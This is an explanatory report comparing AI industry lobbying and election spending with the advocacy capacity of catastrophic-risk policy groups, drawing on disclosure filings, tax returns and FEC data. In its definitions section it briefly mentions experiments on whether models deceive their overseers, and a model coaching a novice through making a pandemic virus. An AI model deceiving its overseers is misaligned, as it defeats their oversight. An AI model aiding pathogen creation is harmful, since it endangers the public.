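# AI industry lobbying money and the advocacy capacity of catastrophic-risk policy groups

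## What is being compared, and where do the numbers come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and nonprofits that want tighter rules for AI both lobby the United States government and must disclose part of what they spend doing so. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported $1,560,000 in federal lobbying expenses and seven lobbyists for January to March 2026. Encode AI (2025), a Washington nonprofit, reported $50,000 and two lobbyists for April to June 2025. Anthropic's spending figure is about 31 times Encode AI's.

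That ratio depends on which groups and dates are compared. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another nonprofit, reported $230,000 for July to September 2024, and Anthropic's figure in that ratio is less than seven times as much. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic is also an imperfect proxy for its industry, because its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, among other subjects.

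The industry side consists of AI developers, the larger technology firms that build or sell AI (including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), their trade associations and the election committees they fund. The risk advocates are organizations that try to change law or policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The American Security Fund fits this definition fairly clearly, since its outside lobbying firm, Allegiance Strategies (2025), describes it as a nonprofit "advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity". Encode AI fits less clearly because it also lobbies on sexual imagery online.

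Many organizations that lobby on AI belong to neither camp. In *Generative Influence*, Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady (2026) of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 5,016 pairings of a lobbyist with a corporate client on AI issues in 2025 and 1,094 with a non-corporate client. The non-corporate count includes unions and universities as well as advocacy groups, so it overstates the risk advocates' presence, probably by a lot.

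People worried about AI risk make the comparison for two reasons. First, they fear that money will decide what the law says. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. They argue that lobbyists, most of them corporate, have "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", though counting lobbyists cannot by itself establish this. Second, donors and job-seekers want to know where additional money or effort would achieve most.

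### Three terms

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The term covers a model that coaches a novice through making a pandemic virus, but not a hiring program that discriminates, however badly it treats applicants. Lobbyists also use the term. One lobbying record republished by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, lists a client's issue as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence".

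A group's advocacy capacity is the staff, budget and political standing it can use to influence what legislatures and agencies do, so a large research budget adds to it only indirectly. Asking a senator's staff to fund experiments on whether models deceive their overseers is advocacy, but running those experiments is research. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has a separate sister organization for advocacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes federal and state policies to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

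Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem, and people use it as a sign of how much additional resources would achieve. Another $50,000 a quarter would double Encode AI's reported lobbying spending and raise Anthropic's by about 3%. But neglectedness alone doesn't show whether doubling a small effort buys more influence than adding 3% to a large one.

### Lobbying reports

Most of the lobbying figures come from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate manage the disclosure system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure*. A 2007 law increased the frequency of reports to quarterly.

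An organization that employs its own lobbyists must register only if it meets every one of the tests listed in Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2018):

- An employee makes more than one lobbying contact, such as a meeting with a senator's staff.
- An employee spends more than 20% of working time on lobbying over any three-month period.
- The organization spends more than a set sum on lobbying in a calendar quarter.

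Since 1 January 2025, an organization with in-house lobbyists has had to register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter, according to the Clerk of the House. An outside lobbying firm must register for a client once its income from that client passes $3,500 in a quarter. Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025) adds that the thresholds are adjusted for inflation every four years, so the current ones should last until the start of 2029.

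The time test affects who appears in the record more than the dollar test does. Suppose a policy analyst works 60 days in a quarter and spends ten of them meeting with congressional staff or preparing for those meetings. That is about 17% of her time, below the 20% threshold, so she is not a lobbyist under the Act. If none of her colleagues meets the threshold either, their employer need not register, whatever its budget.

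Charities may use the tax-law definition of lobbying for their LDA calculations. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026) calls this definition and the LDA's own "very different." Fewer contacts with executive agencies count as lobbying under the tax definition. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) points out that a group that works mostly on agency rules might therefore stay under the 20% line by choosing it.

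Lobbying reports are due about three weeks after the quarter closes. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* set 21 April 2025 as the deadline for reports covering January to March of that year. Among the common sources on political money, only some election reports come out sooner.

### One filing, line by line

Encode AI's report for the second quarter of 2025 is short enough to read in full. The line numbers below come from the standard form, which also appears in the Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026).

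| Line | What the form asks for | Encode AI's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Registrant and client | Encode AI Corporation, both times |
| 8 | Year and quarter | 2025, second quarter |
| 12 or 13 | Income (lobbying firms) or expenses (organizations), to the nearest $10,000 | $50,000 in expenses |
| 14 | Accounting method | A, the LDA's own definitions |
| 15 | General issue areas | Defense; government issues; law enforcement; science and technology |
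| 16 | Specific issues | The annual defense authorization bill, H.R. 1 and the Take It Down Act |
| 17 | Bodies lobbied | House, Senate and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) |
| 18 | Lobbyists, with any past official posts | Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen; no past posts |
| 19, 25–29 | Foreign interests, affiliates, lobbyists' convictions | Nothing |

Lines 1 and 7 match because Encode AI lobbied with its own staff. When a client hires a firm, the firm files the report and lists the money as income on line 12. For example, Allegiance Strategies reported $30,000 from the American Security Fund for the third quarter of 2025. An organization with in-house lobbyists includes its payments to outside firms in its own expenses, so adding the firms' income to those expenses counts the same money twice.

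The $50,000 on line 13 is a good-faith estimate, rounded from a figure that could be anywhere from $45,000 to $55,000. Rounding could therefore change Encode AI's figure by up to a tenth in either direction, but it barely affects Anthropic's. The reporting method on line 14 also affects the total. Methods B and C use definitions from the tax code, and method C's definition also covers lobbying on state legislation and appeals to the public. Two organizations that did identical work could therefore report different sums if they used different methods.

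Encode AI was fairly specific on lines 15 and 16, which describe the work. Its defense entry covers a DARPA program on AI reliability and a proposal to add policies on weapons of mass destruction to some military purchasing rules, both of which are catastrophic-risk work by any reasonable reading. Its law enforcement entry concerns the removal of child sexual exploitation imagery. Line 13 gives a single sum for all of this work, and the form has no place to divide it by issue.

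The form also has no place for filers to state their position. Encode AI, for example, listed the pre-emption provisions of H.R. 1, the large budget bill of 2025. Pre-emption means that a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. A supporter and an opponent of pre-emption could fill in line 16 with the same words, so readers have to check a filer's press releases, letters or testimony to learn which side it took.

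Other filers disclose less detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its 2024 report, described most of its work as "issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" and named no bill there. By contrast, Allegiance Strategies' report for the third quarter of 2025 still lists bills from 2023 alongside current ones. The 2023 bills lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, but a keyword search would still count them.

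The head counts come from line 18. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2025), a lobbying firm, listed 15 people for the data company Scale AI in the first quarter of 2025 and reported $60,000 of income, or $4,000 per person. Anthropic's figure for early 2026 was about $223,000 per person. Tanglis and O'Grady count lobbyist-client relationships, so one lobbyist working for five clients counts five times. They had a good reason to use this unit, because a plain count of people misses a lobbyist who takes on more clients. But it counts Scale AI's one modest contract as 15 and Anthropic's whole in-house team as seven.

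### What each kind of group may do

A nonprofit's tax status determines how much lobbying and campaigning it may do. Charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but in return they may not campaign and may do only a limited amount of lobbying (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Those that opt into the code's spending test may spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, plus smaller shares of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million a year. Under this test, a charity that spends $2 million a year may put up to $250,000 of it into lobbying.

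Social welfare organizations, covered by section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may lobby without limit. They may also campaign, as long as campaigning is not their primary activity (Joint Committee on Taxation, *Present Law and Background*, 2022). Trade associations, covered by section 501(c)(6), may do both on the same terms. Donors to a 501(c)(4) cannot claim a charitable deduction, but the group does not have to publish their names. This is why a charity commonly does the research while a sister 501(c)(4) does the lobbying.

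Election money goes through political action committees (PACs). A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may set up a company PAC. This PAC collects voluntary gifts from employees and shareholders, up to $5,000 a person each year, and can usually give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Nonprofits can set up similar PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money from a company's treasury, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. Its uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate is called an independent expenditure.

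PACs of both kinds report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and must name donors who give more than $200 in a year. They file often in an election season. One report from ARI PAC (2026), the committee of Americans for Responsible Innovation, covered only the three weeks from 14 May to 3 June. PACs must also report large independent expenditures within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before a vote. But press reports often mix figures from these filings with figures from the groups themselves. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) used FEC data for what the two biggest AI committees had spent, at least $44 million by the end of June, but used the groups' own figure for what they had raised, over $200 million.

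Donors are harder to identify when their money passes through a 501(c)(4). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 to Jobs and Democracy PAC, an affiliated super PAC that backs Democrats who favor AI safety rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The FEC record lists Public First Action as the source but does not list the group's own donors. Anthropic is a known donor, but Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of what Public First Action had passed to super PACs came from other donors, who had not revealed their identities.

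### Tax returns

LDA reports cover only lobbying, so figures for a nonprofit's size usually come from Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt groups file with the Internal Revenue Service. It lists revenue, expenses, assets, number of employees and the pay of top officers, and larger groups also use it to describe their programs. Form 990 is the best public source on advocacy capacity, but the data arrive late. The return is due four and a half months after the financial year ends, and a routine extension adds six months, so spending from January 2025 might not appear until November 2026.

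The delay can hide fast growth, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund shows. The fund formed in 2023, and InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, had found no tax return from it as of June 2024. Its 2023 return, summarized in Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, shows two employees, revenue of $718,870 and expenses of $139,139. For 2024, Siviq, another compiler of tax returns, lists revenue of $3,577,153 and expenses of $2,394,762. The fund spent about 17 times as much in 2024 as its 2023 return showed.

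## How much do technology and AI companies spend on federal lobbying?

The eight firms in the table below spent roughly $83 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta and Amazon together accounted for more than half of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for less than a tenth. Except for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, the totals cover all the companies' lobbying, including on taxes, trade and children's online safety. Company lobbying figures come out every quarter, so they are more recent than the figures in nonprofits' tax returns.

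Federal lobbying spending, in millions of dollars (a dash means that none of the reports named below gives a figure):

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.2 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Amazon | – | – | 17.9 | 8.8 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 | – |
| Microsoft | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 5.6 | – |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 | part of 7.5 |
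| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | part of 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 0.2 | under 1.5 | 3.0–3.5 | 3.5 | part of 7.5 |
| Andreessen Horowitz (outside firms only) | – | 0.3 | 1.0 | – | – |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, in which the political reform group Issue One analyzed lobbying filings. Issue One's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums* (Minkin, 2025) gives 2024 totals and their change from 2023, from which the 2023 figures for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft can be calculated. Nvidia's 2023 figure also includes December 2022. Amazon's 2025 total comes from DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which draws on Bloomberg, and OpenAI's 2023 total comes from the same publisher's *AI Lobby Expands*.

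The early 2026 column is the sum of two quarters. The January to March figures come from Anthropic's own report, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group that lists Issue One's numbers by company. The April to June figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

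Anthropic's entries for 2024 and 2025 are ranges calculated from partial figures. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023 and then increased its lobbying spending every quarter until the end of 2025, when quarterly spending fell from $1.18 million to $1.1 million. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and less in each quarter of 2024, so its 2024 total must have been less than $1.5 million. The 2025 range is based on the same quarterly figures and on the fact that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

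Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the companies that initially spent the least. Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Anthropic's first-quarter spending rose from $360,000 in 2025 to $1.6 million in 2026, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent more than Nvidia. But Meta's annual spending rose by about $7 million between 2023 and 2025, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in 2025.

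Meta also spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.99 million, while Lockheed Martin, the top spender among defense contractors, spent $4.18 million. Meta's spending may have leveled off, though. It spent $5.9 million from July to September 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), which brings its total for the first nine months to about $19.0 million. Its total for the same months of 2025 was $19.6 million, based on quarterly figures in Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

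### The third quarter of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the figure in the table's last column. That was up 22% from the previous quarter and nearly 60% from a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO also calculated that the three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

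Those totals are higher than the company figures in the table imply. If spending rose 22% to $7.5 million, it was about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies reported only $4.4 million for that quarter. Adding POGO's whole third-quarter figure to the three companies' earlier totals gives at most $31 million since the start of 2024, not $37 million.

POGO's totals may be higher because it added outside firms' income to the companies' own expenses, which would count some money twice. Its growth rates are safer to use than its dollar totals if it counted every quarter the same way.

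### All lobbying by technology companies

Issue One chooses a set of companies and adds up all the lobbying spending they report. This avoids having to decide which lobbying is about AI, but the total includes a great deal that isn't. In the second quarter of 2025, for example, Meta lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum and digital trade as well as AI, according to Axios. Amazon's subjects included satellite communications, music licensing and telehealth. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the money went to lobbying on AI.

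Issue One's set of companies also changes from one report to the next, so its headline totals are not directly comparable. Minkin found that six companies (Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, ByteDance, X and Snap) spent $61.5 million in 2024, and Issue One found that eight companies spent $71 million in 2025. The original six spent about $63 million in 2025, 2.5% more than the year before. The 15% rise in the headline total comes mostly from the addition of Nvidia and OpenAI, which together spent $7.9 million in 2025.

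ByteDance, which owned TikTok's US business, spent $8.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and $10.4 million in 2024, when it was fighting a law that required it to sell the app or face a ban. In each year it spent more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, on a dispute that had little to do with AI policy.

The most recent count is better for measuring growth, because Issue One applied one list of organizations to both years. Eleven companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than the $38 million they spent in the first half of 2025. (The article's subheading assigns the $41.8 million to April to June, but its text and its daily average both fit January to June.)

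Amazon does not seem to be on that list. Issue One's second-quarter figures for individual organizations already add up to about $21.5 million, roughly the whole total for the quarter, without Amazon's $4.4 million. Adding Amazon would raise the half-year total by about a fifth.

Careful counts of the same company's lobbying spending can differ. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 total at $16.6 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $13.1 million. For the second quarter of 2026, their figures are $5.3 million and $3.57 million. Alphabet's larger figures probably include affiliates that file their own reports, such as Waymo, its self-driving car company. The two sources also differ on Microsoft's 2025 spending, at $10.1 million and $9.4 million.

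### Fees for AI lobbying

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, tries to isolate AI lobbying by searching lobbying firms' reports for AI-related keywords and adding up the income on the reports that match. On this count, firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38% more than in the same quarter of 2024. The total since the start of 2023 was nearly $300 million.

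The $130 million could be higher or lower than the amount actually spent on AI lobbying. It could be too high because it includes clients' whole fees, not just the part for AI work. If a firm charges a hospital chain $60,000 to work on drug prices, nurses' visas and AI, the analysts count all $60,000. The keyword list is also broad, with terms such as "robotics," "internet of things," "smart glasses" and "GPU," the type of chip that runs most AI models.

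The figure could be too low because it leaves out companies' own lobbying staff. According to a follow-up by Oprysko (2026), *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 in the first quarter of 2026 for work that included AI, out of nearly $2.4 million in total lobbying. Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. Each amount was about a third of the company's lobbying spending that quarter, so a count of outside firms' income misses the other two thirds.

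The same article puts firms' AI-related income at more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year before. That increase implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million the earlier analysis reported as a record for the last quarter of that year. The two analyses must have counted different things, probably because the later one used a wider definition of AI work, so their figures can't be compared to measure growth between late 2025 and early 2026.

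Bloomberg Government's figures are most useful for showing who is paying. The $130 million includes money from both sides of the copyright dispute. Andreessen Horowitz more than tripled its payments to outside firms in 2025, to $1 million. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

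Some lobbying is mainly an effort to sell to the government. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic paid its outside firms. Oprysko reports that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time as AI disputes grew, and that many had no particular bill in mind. Some wanted federal contracts, while others wanted to know what policy changes were coming.

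### People who lobby on AI

Tanglis and O'Grady of Public Citizen counted lobbyists instead of dollars. They searched the House Clerk's lobbying data for 2020 to 2025 and flagged any report that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or systems, data centers, or a few related terms such as "large language model" and "facial recognition." Each year's total includes every lobbyist who reported such work at least once that year. About 90% of the lobbyists in the 2025 total were included because their reports mentioned AI itself.

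| Tanglis and O'Grady's count | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist-client relationships | 1,672 | 6,110 |
| Lobbyists who reported work on data centers | 68 | 406 |

The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose to 2,210 in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the growth since 2022 came from an increase in the number of organizations lobbying on AI. That number more than tripled, while the average number of AI lobbyists per organization rose only from 5.5 in 2022 to 6.0 in 2025.

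Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 relationships in 2025. They were also 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, the tax software company Intuit with 51, and Amazon and Adobe with 48 each.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 30 or so clients that Tanglis and O'Grady name. Nvidia had 28 lobbyists, the same number as Walmart and the American Hospital Association. The Retail Industry Leaders Association had 31, and the drug industry's main trade group and the medical device maker Medtronic each had 30. Software and services companies accounted for 1,448 relationships, less than a third of the corporate total. The rest came from media, finance, insurance, health care, manufacturing and other industries.

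The 82% figure is good evidence that most lobbyists who raise AI in Washington work for businesses, but not that they work for the AI industry, let alone that they want the same things. A hospital group might lobby over liability for a diagnostic program's mistakes, and a retailer over the software it uses to schedule shifts. Film studios and record labels may be lobbying against AI developers.

These people also don't spend all their time on AI, as Tanglis and O'Grady say. A lobbyist who spends most of the year on credit card fees and mentions AI in one quarterly report counts the same as one of OpenAI's full-time staff. As a rough comparison, Issue One found that Meta had 89 lobbyists on all subjects in 2025, but only 55 appear in Public Citizen's count, so more than a third apparently never mentioned AI in their reports.

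A keyword search can also miss lobbyists who work on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that some lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" on their forms were probably working on data centers. This undercount is likely smaller than the exaggeration from treating every match as an AI lobbyist, though no one can measure either from the filings.

Issue One's head count covers fewer clients than Public Citizen's but more subjects. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. Issue One counted 324 in the second quarter. Alphabet's team grew from 88 to 111, which more than accounts for the increase. Issue One's count is a better measure than Public Citizen's of how many lobbyists the largest AI companies can call on, but it includes people who work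 on antitrust or child safety and never on AI.

### Trade associations and AI coalitions

Companies also lobby through associations, whose spending doesn't appear under any one member's name. Besides the Chamber of Commerce, Public Citizen's list includes the Information Technology Industry Council with 45 AI lobbyists, the Business Roundtable with 42 and the National Venture Capital Association with 31. The Chamber and the Business Roundtable represent companies from across the economy, so AI is one of their many concerns.

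Trade associations that mainly represent technology companies spend much less on federal lobbying than their largest members do. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice $60,000, according to Issue One, while Meta spent nearly $6 million. NetChoice, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, spent a record $677,500 in 2024. Minkin notes that it also sues to block laws it opposes, such as California's design code for websites that children use. Its lobbying spending therefore understates its importance.

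The Data Center Coalition, a newer group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, spent $123,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, $125,000 in the second and $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. Its lobbyists contacted the White House and other agencies. It lobbies mostly on electricity and construction, so a member could support its work and still favor strict safety rules for AI models.

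The AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025, brings together Meta, Microsoft, Google and Andreessen Horowitz with energy companies such as ExxonMobil and Duke Energy. Its bipartisan co-chairs are former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves. The coalition had not yet appeared in any lobbying report when Tanglis and O'Grady published their count in February 2026.

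## How much election money has each side spent, and what did it win?

In elections, unlike in lobbying, the side that wants stricter AI rules has kept pace with the industry. By late June 2026, "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million on that year's US races and "pro-innovation" committees $22 million, according to a count by the news site Transformer cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). But about $19 million of the pro-safety money supported one congressional candidate, who lost. In all other races, the pro-innovation side had spent more, roughly $14 million to $9 million.

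Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. That total comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each with one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

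### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the group's backers were putting $100 million toward AI-friendly politicians. The group wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override state laws. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network also includes a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a page of White's tracker, the founders modeled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist.

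Very few donors supplied the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Those gifts total $75 million, almost as much as the $75.8 million that Citation Needed reported in early July for the network's three super PACs combined. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, also lists the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity among the main donors.

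The Brockmans had committed $50 million, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. But *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman pulled the second $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, had no employee-funded PAC and did not direct Leading the Future. It added that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes this, reporting that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The $25 million in known gifts came from the Brockmans.

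### Meta and smaller groups

Meta funds separate committees. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts Meta's funding at $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $65 million for new partisan PACs, though the $65 million may include the $45 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, counted only $1.9 million of spending by Meta up to 22 June, though Meta may also have spent money on state races that the tracker missed.

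Another group, Alliance for a Better Future, which White (2026) calls a conservative AI group in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, spent about $2 million on Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and its candidate lost in all four. White also describes a Kansas ad in which the group promoted AI and warned about left-wing politicians regulating the technology.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

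Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It has a parent 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and three super PACs. Public First PAC works with both parties, Jobs and Democracy PAC is for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC is for Republicans. Carson expected to be outspent, telling Business Insider that his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, while the other had $100 million and 15%.

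Public First Action later announced that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates. Anthropic had given $20 million at that point, so at least $60 million came from elsewhere if the group's total is right. Public First PAC discloses its donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Its second-quarter report shows that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios.

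Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Announcing the first gift on 12 February, Anthropic (2026) said the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention any limit on election spending. The same day, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money to back political candidates. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had made both gifts exclusively for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use either to influence any candidate's election.

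Because of the restriction, the $40 million doesn't belong in the super PACs' totals. If Public First Action has followed the restriction, the nearly $10 million it gave Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter came entirely from other donors. But Anthropic's gifts can still help the election effort indirectly, because a group that pays for its staff and policy work with restricted money can spend more of its unrestricted money on campaigns. The group can also pay for issue ads. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), these ads may address a political topic as long as they don't urge a vote for a particular candidate.

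Other committees support the same cause. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4), according to Curi. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to the group, which was created partly to counter the OpenAI president's network. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, also works mainly on AI regulation.

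### Why the totals differ

A network's announced total can be more than twice what its super PACs report to the FEC. Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The FEC reports for the same period showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Money held by Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), could explain some of the difference. Pledges could explain some too, because promised money may not arrive, as the Brockmans' missing $25 million shows.

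Super PACs report large independent expenditures within days, but these networks have reported their receipts after each quarter closes. The table combines figures from Citation Needed, each group's own announcements, including the one in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the cash balances in the second-quarter reports.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
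|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to the group | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (before Anthropic's July gift) |
| Raised by the three super PACs, as listed on 9 July | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Independent expenditures, as listed on 9 July | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Super PAC cash on 30 June | $31.5 million (lead committee only) | $2.1 million |

The spending figures in the table run about three months later than the receipts, which is why Public First appears to have spent more than twice what it raised. Its $9.2 million in receipts must leave out most of the second quarter, when Public First Action's transfer alone was larger than that. Leading the Future's $75.8 million in receipts likewise equals the $50.8 million it raised in 2025 plus the $25 million its lead committee raised in the first quarter of 2026.

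Trackers also disagree about which side had spent more as of June. Citation Needed showed Leading the Future ahead of Public First by about $4 million, while Transformer showed the pro-safety side ahead by about $6 million. Transformer's category covers pro-safety committees in general, not just the Public First network, which probably explains most of the difference. As recently as April, Transformer showed the pro-innovation side ahead, $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

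Later figures suggest that the pro-safety side kept its lead. Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, which would bring its total to roughly $35 million, not counting any primary spending after early July. But the $48 million includes individual donations, which super PAC trackers leave out, so the gap between the two sides' committees was probably smaller than $13 million.

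Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and key individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. This widely quoted figure cannot show how much each side spent, because it combines the donors to both networks. Combining them makes sense for a group worried about corporate money in general, but using the total to measure opposition to AI safety rules would wrongly count Anthropic as an opponent.

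### The New York primary

Alex Bores, the $19 million candidate, was a state assembly member who ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes reporting requirements and penalties on AI companies. Leading the Future supported the weaker version that the governor signed but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

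By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June vote, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, Stan reports. Spending by other pro-safety groups brings the total in his support to the $19 million Rogelberg reports.

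These sums are approximate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, about $2 million less than Stan's figures imply. Even the lower figure is 42% of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries.

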